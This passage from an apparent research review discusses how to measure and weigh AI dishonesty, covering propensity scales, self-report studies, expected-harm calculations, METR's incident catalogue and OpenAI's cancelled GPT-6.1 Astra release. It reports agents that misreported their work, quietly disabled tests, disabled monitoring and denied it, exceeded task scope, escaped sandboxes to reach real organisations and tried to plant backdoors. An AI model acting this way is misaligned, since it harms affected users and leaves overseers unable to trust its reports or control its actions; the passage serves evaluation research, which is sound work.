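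P = A × σ(a′(θ − b₁)) × σ(a′(b₂ − θ)).

Here r is half the band's width, a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, and A = 1/σ(a′r)². These adjustments make success certain at the middle of the band and about 50% likely at its edges. Suppose a task has limits of −2 and 4, and a = 1. A model at 1 is certain to succeed, a model at −2 has a 52% chance, and a model at −3 has a 20% chance.

The adjustments deal with narrow bands. In the paper's example, a system that prefers red has to choose whichever pot holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red causes failure. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. The band is narrower in the first case, but a system without this preference should succeed in both. Without the adjustments, the formula would give that system a lower chance of success in the first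 case.

The researchers measure a model's tendency by having a language model estimate the band for each question from a written guide, then finding the value of θ that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. They tested 12 models, using standing instructions that pushed each tendency to one of seven levels from −3 to +3. In most cases, the measured tendency correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or higher. The scale therefore responds to real changes in behaviour, but a value measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

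The researchers also tested whether tendencies help predict results on other tasks. They collected 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer. For each model, a classifier predicted which questions it would get right, using ratings of 18 abilities that each question required. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about, raised the average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.689 when the instructions were neutral. On six existing benchmarks, adding ratings for three tendencies improved predictions by 0.019 when the classifier's training data excluded the benchmark being tested, with gains for ten of the 12 models. When the training data included other questions from the same benchmark, the gain was only 0.0015, which could be chance.

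These small gains come from adding ratings of which tendencies each question tests, and the classifier still learns from the model's results on other questions. This falls short of measuring a model's θ in one setting and using it to predict the model's behaviour in a very different one.

Neither this work nor its successor measures honesty. The four traits in the original study are a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. The October 2026 battery by Romero and colleagues extends the method to 28 traits and 8,376 multiple-choice items. The traits closest to honesty are ultracrepidarianism and Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for gain. The researchers have not yet used the battery to estimate any model's traits. They checked whether a language model, given an item, would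 recover the band that the item's generator had intended. The model matched both limits of the band exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level of both for 83.2%.

An honesty scale could use the same approach, with items that offer increasingly strong reasons to lie. A model's θ would be the strength of temptation at which it lies half the time. Similar θ values for the same model across coding, medicine and bookkeeping would be direct evidence of a general disposition.

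### Consistency within one model

A model's answers about its own honesty may not predict its behaviour, though asking takes much less work than testing. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' descriptions of their own personalities are stable but do not consistently predict what the models do in tasks, including tasks on honesty and flattery.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that the questions had been too general. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for a specific task, then gave them the task. They repeated this about 54 times per model in each condition, varying the model's standing instructions and the randomness of its replies, so that they could calculate a correlation within each model and average it across models. Answers to general personality questions barely predicted behaviour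 (a correlation of 0.07 at best), but answers to the specific questions predicted it much better when they came before the task in the same conversation.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Flattery | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

For flattery, the association disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The researchers found that answering the questionnaire changed how much the models flattered. Across matched runs, a model's flattery after answering the questions had no relation to its flattery without them (−0.02), while the equivalent figure for honesty was 0.45. An evaluator who asks a model about its conduct just before testing it may therefore measure the effect of the questions.

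The honesty result is encouraging but narrow, because the task tests how well a model states and updates its confidence in its answers, which is closer to hiding uncertainty than to making false claims about work. Models also differed greatly. Over all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive association across separate conversations, while Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models character descriptions to adopt made their self-descriptions more stable but lowered the honesty correlation from 0.53 to 0.38.

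### Systematic and random failures

Repeating the same prompt shows whether a model fails in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely random.

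In one study, researchers tested models on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety, usually running each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their failures became. This held even among repeated runs of the same question, where shorter and longer runs were similarly accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than its smaller ones on easy questions and more randomly on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

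The study did not measure lying, but the same division applies to it. If a lie counts as 1 and an honest reply as 0, and p is the probability of a lie on a given prompt, then the average squared error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p). The random share of the error is therefore 1 − p. If a model lies in 1% of runs, 99% of its error is random by this measure. A steady 1% rate is still a disposition, though, so the lies are not accidents without a cause.

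Across many prompts, the random share shows how concentrated the lies are. Suppose a model lies in 10% of its replies to 100 prompts. If it always lies on ten of them and never on the rest, the random share is 0, and an auditor can look for what those ten have in common. If it lies 10% of the time on every prompt, the random share is 90%, and the auditor has no such group of prompts to examine.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lies on MASK clustered on certain prompts. It lied on 26.6% of items with one try and 42.1% with ten, which gives a rough measure of the clustering. If that 42.1% of items accounts for essentially all its lies, it lied on those items about 63% of the time on average. At most about 37% of the error is then random, so most of it comes from a consistent response to particular prompts.

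## How severity and frequency are weighed

A developer may know how often its model deceives people, and on which prompts, and still have to decide whether the model is fit to release. For that it needs some way to compare many small falsehoods with a few serious ones. The usual starting point is expected harm, which for each kind of misconduct is

expected harm = p × N × h,

where p is the rate per reply, N is the number of replies, and h is the average harm per case.

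In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 passed off a calculation as a web search in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. An assistant that did this at the same rate would do it about 350,000 times in one billion replies. If each case did one unit of harm, the total would be 350,000 units. Suppose the assistant also committed a grave deception, such as concealing a security flaw in software it had written, once in every ten million replies. That would be only 100 cases, but at 10,000 units of harm each, they would total 1,000,000 units. The grave deception would do nearly three times as much harm as the trivial one, although the trivial one would be 3,500 times as common.

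This result depends on the figure of 10,000, which is invented. The two totals would be equal if a grave act did 3,500 times as much harm as a trivial one, and at 1,000 times, the false search claims would outweigh the grave acts by 3.5 to 1. Nobody has measured the ratio. If a unit of harm is a minute of somebody's time, 10,000 units is about a month of full-time work, but a concealed security flaw might do no harm or far more than that.

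The rate of the grave act is also poorly known, which makes the largest part of the total harm the most uncertain part. By the rule of three, finding no grave act in a million randomly chosen replies is still compatible with a rate of three per million, 30 times the assumed rate. Over a billion replies, that rate would mean 3,000 grave acts and 30 million units of harm.

The average harm per case can mislead too. Suppose 99 of the 100 grave acts fail and the other one does a million units of damage. The average is still 10,000, but someone who examined 50 of them at random would have an even chance of seeing only failures, and might conclude that such acts are harmless.

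### What counts as one case

The formula also requires deciding what to count. In the British test where a Claude model tried to plant malicious code, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), AISI warned against reading these as 19 independent breaches, because most belonged to a few connected chains of behaviour and one agent was responsible for most of them. Multiplying 19 by the harm of a whole attack would count the same attack several times. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but AISI has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions, so the two numbers don't show which model takes such actions more often.

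Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three serious incidents. In each, Claude models reached the open internet from a supposedly sealed environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but with only three cases, the 95% confidence interval extends from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000.

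These incidents were also possible only because a faulty set-up had left the internet within reach, although the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. If the fault affected only 1,000 of the runs (an invented figure), Claude broke in three times per 1,000 runs with internet access, about 140 times the overall rate. The rate among runs with access is more relevant to a company that plans to give agents internet access. The incidents are also better examples of overreach than of deception, since the models may have believed that the targets were part of the exercise.

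Much misconduct falls between trivial and grave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in around 2%, and the two groups could overlap. In some severe cases, an agent falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved its work, or reasoned that it should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

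At a rate of 2%, a million sessions would contain about 20,000 severe misrepresentations. If each did just 50 units of harm, together they would do as much harm as the 100 grave acts in the earlier example. The 2% rate comes from sessions in a public data set and Transluce's own traffic, so it may not hold for coding agents in general. But a calculation with only trivial and grave categories could easily leave out the kind of misconduct that does the most damage.

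### METR's catalogue of incidents

Some evaluators grade severity without quantifying harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, did this for a report on AI agents inside the companies that develop them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions.

METR scores each case on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources it was not supposed to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists lying to users, discouraging them from investigating a falsehood, and erasing evidence as examples.

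Each scale has four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Agents in the lowest tier stayed within the bounds of their task. Agents higher up subverted routine security or monitoring, and those in the top tier could resist an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. That finding is now out of date. According to Ekonomist's *OpenAI testlerinde şok davranış*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had disabled monitoring during internal tests and that one of them denied it when asked.

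A rival scale from the think tank IST also does not include an estimate of harm. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* uses five warning levels for loss of control, starting at Level 0 for normal operation. Its indicators include deception, unauthorised acquisition of resources and attempts at self-preservation. IST puts the incidents of 2026 at Level 2. METR grades each incident separately, whereas IST judges what a group of incidents indicates about the risk of losing control.

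### How incidents get onto the list

METR drew 18 of the 44 incidents in its catalogue from its own evaluations. It had found more than 100 solutions there that involved cheating, and kept only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. So although 57% of the catalogued incidents combine overreach with deception, the catalogue doesn't establish that rate for agents' misconduct in general.

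Choosing which cases to list can greatly change how common deception appears. Suppose 20 of 100 cheating solutions involve deception, and a reviewer who finds deceptive cases more interesting lists ten of those 20 but only eight of the other 80. Deception then appears in 56% of the listed cases, compared with 20% of all the cheating solutions. The reviewer may have graded every case correctly, and the list would be a good source of examples to study, but its proportions would depend on the reviewer's interests as much as on the agents' behaviour.

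Another 24 incidents came from public documents. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them (13 from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, seven from the one for Opus 4.7, and one from the one for Opus 4.6), and a post from OpenAI supplied the other three. METR included only incidents that a company had described in enough detail, so a company that investigates its models closely and publishes the results will appear more often. The counts therefore don't show how often one company's models misbehave compared with another's, or how much worse one model is than another.

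The last two incidents came from companies that shared them anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

The wider project allowed for other omissions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. Any company could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its private information. Those that stayed could redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these terms makes the report easier to interpret.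 Still, each of these terms would tend to leave out bad news rather than good.

This publication bias can also reinforce itself. If customers or regulators treat the number of published incidents as a measure of danger, a developer can look safer by publishing less. Requiring developers to report every incident above a stated severity would weaken that incentive, though they would still have a reason to grade incidents leniently or not to look for them.

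### Difficulty of discovery as a measure of severity

METR grades deception by how hard it would be to discover, which differs from how much harm it does. The two are connected. The average harm per case can be written as

h = c × d,

where c is the probability that nobody stops the act in time and d is the damage it does if nobody stops it. An act that is harder to discover has a higher c, but its d could be almost anything. An agent might hide a harmless shortcut extremely well, or delete a company's customer records in plain sight. The first would get the higher score for deception, although most people would rather have the first happen to them.

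Concealment is still worth grading. The damage depends heavily on where the agent is working, since the same false report could be harmless in a practice exercise and fatal in a hospital. Its skill at concealment is more likely to carry over from one job to another. The grade also gives a company some idea of how much oversight it needs. Grading by actual damage would treat failed attempts as trivial. AISI reported no real-world harm from the agents in its cyber test, but few people would conclude that their conduct was harmless.

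However, the tiers can't replace h in the expected-harm formula, because they rank incidents but don't show how much more serious one is than another. An act in the fourth tier might be twice as serious as one in the second, or a million times as serious, so averaging the tier scores or multiplying them by a rate would give a number with no clear meaning.

The catalogue also overrepresents deceptions that are easy to catch, as any count of detected cases does. So the fact that only five of the 44 deceptions could have fooled a closer look is weak evidence that more convincing ones are rare.

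Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, sets each incident's exact position within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7, and at least 21 involve Anthropic's models. The grader might judge its own conduct or that of related models too leniently. It might also underestimate how hard a deception was to discover, because it reads a description written after someone had worked out what happened. The tiers limit the effect of such errors, which can move an incident within its tier but not into another. METR also acknowledges that public accounts of many incidents contain very little information to grade.

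### How developers reach a verdict

Developers have to use such findings to make decisions about particular models, and their verdicts can be very different from a count of incidents. For example, Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 rates the risk that the model's misaligned actions would substantially enable catastrophic outcomes as "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

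A frequency rating given in words has no agreed numerical meaning. One reader might take it as one chance in 1,000 and another as one in a million, and their estimates of expected harm would differ by a factor of 1,000. Such a rating is easier to defend than a number nobody can verify, but it is hard to compare across models or to prove wrong.

METR also says it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against frequent and obvious disasters, but much weaker evidence against harm that is rare or well hidden. Developers also don't have such a record when they decide whether to release a model.

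OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model in September 2026, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Counting only the more serious flags prevents trivial ones from determining the result. But the strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags, because chance could easily explain a fall from four to two but would be very unlikely to explain a fall from 200 to 100.

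The card also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The monitors may therefore have caught a smaller share of Astra's misconduct, so misconduct may not have fallen by as large a proportion as flags did. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

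### The release that OpenAI cancelled

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without asking the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

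Neither the dishonesty nor the overreach is obviously catastrophic. A coding agent that misreports its work resembles everyday assistants that overstate how much they have finished, although a more capable agent can do more damage before anyone notices. OpenAI therefore appears to have abandoned a release over fairly ordinary dishonesty combined with overreach.

Jain described the decision as involving a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", stopping before a task is finished. A model that works harder to get past obstacles may also be more likely to get past the limits its user has set. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and to use the same underlying model to train later models,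 with rewards for the right behaviour.

None of these accounts gives a numerical threshold, and the release that followed makes one harder to infer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the new system card, which rates the model level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but describes it as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

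OpenAI cancelled one model partly because of how it reported its work, then released another that was worse in this respect than its previous release. These decisions may be consistent. The second model's fault may have been milder, OpenAI may treat omissions as less serious than false statements, or the decisions may have depended mainly on whether the models stayed within scope. Outsiders could tell only if OpenAI published the rates for all three models and the limit it applied.

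Mowshowitz objects to taking comfort from similar scores. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve, so a model that only matches its predecessor is falling behind those challenges. A more capable agent with wider access can also do more damage per case. If h rises in the expected-harm formula while p stays the same, the risk rises too.

### Average, worst case or threshold

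Evaluators who lack a reliable figure for h can use a simpler rule and judge a model by its average rate of misconduct, by the worst act anyone has found, or by whether it has ever crossed a fixed line. These rules can give different results, as the table shows for two invented models. The table assigns one unit of harm to a trivial falsehood and 10,000 to a grave act, as before.

| | Model A | Model B |
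|---|---|---|
| Trivial falsehoods per 100,000 replies | 35 | 5 |
| Grave acts per 10 million replies | 1 | 3 |
| Expected harm over a billion replies | 1.35 million | 3.05 million |
| Chance of a grave act in a test of a million replies | 10% | 26% |

Model B is about seven times better than Model A by average rate, but more than twice as bad by expected harm. The worst case found and the fixed line would probably not separate the models, because there is about a 67% chance that neither test contains a grave act. There is also a 7% chance that only Model A's test contains one, which would make Model A look worse even though it is the safer model.

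An evaluator can estimate the average rate without bias from a random sample, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. The rate describes what most users will encounter, and it is a sensible basis for choosing between assistants whose mistakes are easy to correct. It also discourages overreaction to a single lurid case. Its weakness is that a drop in trivial falsehoods can offset a rise in grave acts. If a developer halved Model A's trivial falsehoods while its grave acts doubled, the average rate would fall by almost half, but expected harm would rise from 1.35 million to about 2.2 million.

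Those who judge a system by its worst case can reply that some losses are irreversible, and that a good record elsewhere does not make up for them. Nobody would excuse a bank clerk's theft just because thousands of the clerk's other transactions were honest. As in red-teaming, a single discovered deception also refutes any claim that the model never deceives in that way.

The worst case found depends on how hard evaluators look. If a model commits a grave act in one of every 10,000 test runs, an evaluator who performs 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing one, and an evaluator who performs 100,000 is almost certain to. The more thorough evaluator is therefore likely to report the worse result. Fixing the search effort makes the comparison fairer. OpenAI does this in a test of resistance to harmful requests, which a model passes only if it withstands all n of an attacker's attempts.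 If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the model passes 99% of the time when n is 1 but only 37% of the time when n is 100.

A fixed threshold avoids much of the dispute over units of harm. The developer decides in advance that a certain act, such as deliberately falsifying the results of a safety test, will stop a release, no matter how rare it is or how well the model otherwise behaves. This rule is easy to explain and hard to weaken under commercial pressure. It suits acts whose harm is enormous but impossible to estimate, because the developer can apply it without putting a number on the harm.

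Someone still has to define the act and decide whether a particular case was deliberate. A zero-tolerance rule also becomes harder to satisfy as testing increases, which gives developers a reason to test less. A clean test cannot rule out very rare acts, so staying below the threshold does not show that a model is safe. A threshold is more useful for triggering action once someone has found a grave act.

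A developer can combine these rules because they serve different purposes. It could track everyday falsehoods with a measured average, compare worst cases found with a fixed amount of testing, and halt a release after any confirmed grave act until it finds the cause. It would still have to decide which acts count as grave, which measurement can't settle because the decision is partly a judgement about values.

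### Whether a minor lie should count as a warning

A minor lie does little harm by itself, but it might deserve more weight if models that tell minor lies are more likely to commit serious deceptions. The added weight depends on how common minor lies are among models that would never commit a serious deception.

Suppose one model in 20 is prone to grave deception, and that all of these models also tell minor lies, as do 90% of the others. Finding that a model has told a minor lie then raises the probability that it is prone to grave deception from 5% to only 5.5%. Current assistants all seem to tell some small falsehoods, so finding one is very weak evidence of a tendency towards grave deception.

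A lie that covers up an act outside the agent's authority could be better evidence that a model is dangerous. If 60% of dangerous models told such lies and only 10% of the others did, a single case would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to 24%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the 25 incidents in which METR found both overreach and deception may deserve particular attention.

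Small and grave deceptions may also have the same cause. AISI said that nobody had told the agent in its cyber test to deceive, and that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task" (quoted by Help Net Security). The same explanation fits an agent that reports unfinished work as finished. METR similarly found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to have done so. If both kinds of deception come from a readiness to deceive for the sake of a task, a trivial case may differ from a grave one mainly in the agent's task and tools.

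But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. Many small deceptions had occurred without this graver behavior, so anyone who treated each one as a sign of a plan to seize power would have raised many false alarms. The close agreement between everyday faults and Petri's scores doesn't show that small deceptions predict grave ones either, because Petri's overall score may consist largely of minor faults.

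A drop in minor faults does not guarantee a drop in serious ones. GPT-6.1 Astra left tasks unfinished less often than earlier models, but it was worse at staying within its authority and at reporting what it had done. A developer that tracked only unfinished tasks would have seen an improvement.

A weak warning can still justify a response that takes little effort. One false claim about a web search is a poor reason to cancel a release, but it may well justify a few hours of further tests. METR has proposed something similar for more serious cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026), companies would log every incident and investigate the worst in depth, preferably under independent researchers who could run the models and examine their training data. Investigators would ask, among other things, whether the agent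 would have been willing to go further under different circumstances. For a minor lie, they could return the model to the point just before it lied, raise the stakes in steps, from a false claim about a search to one about a safety test, and record where the lying stops.
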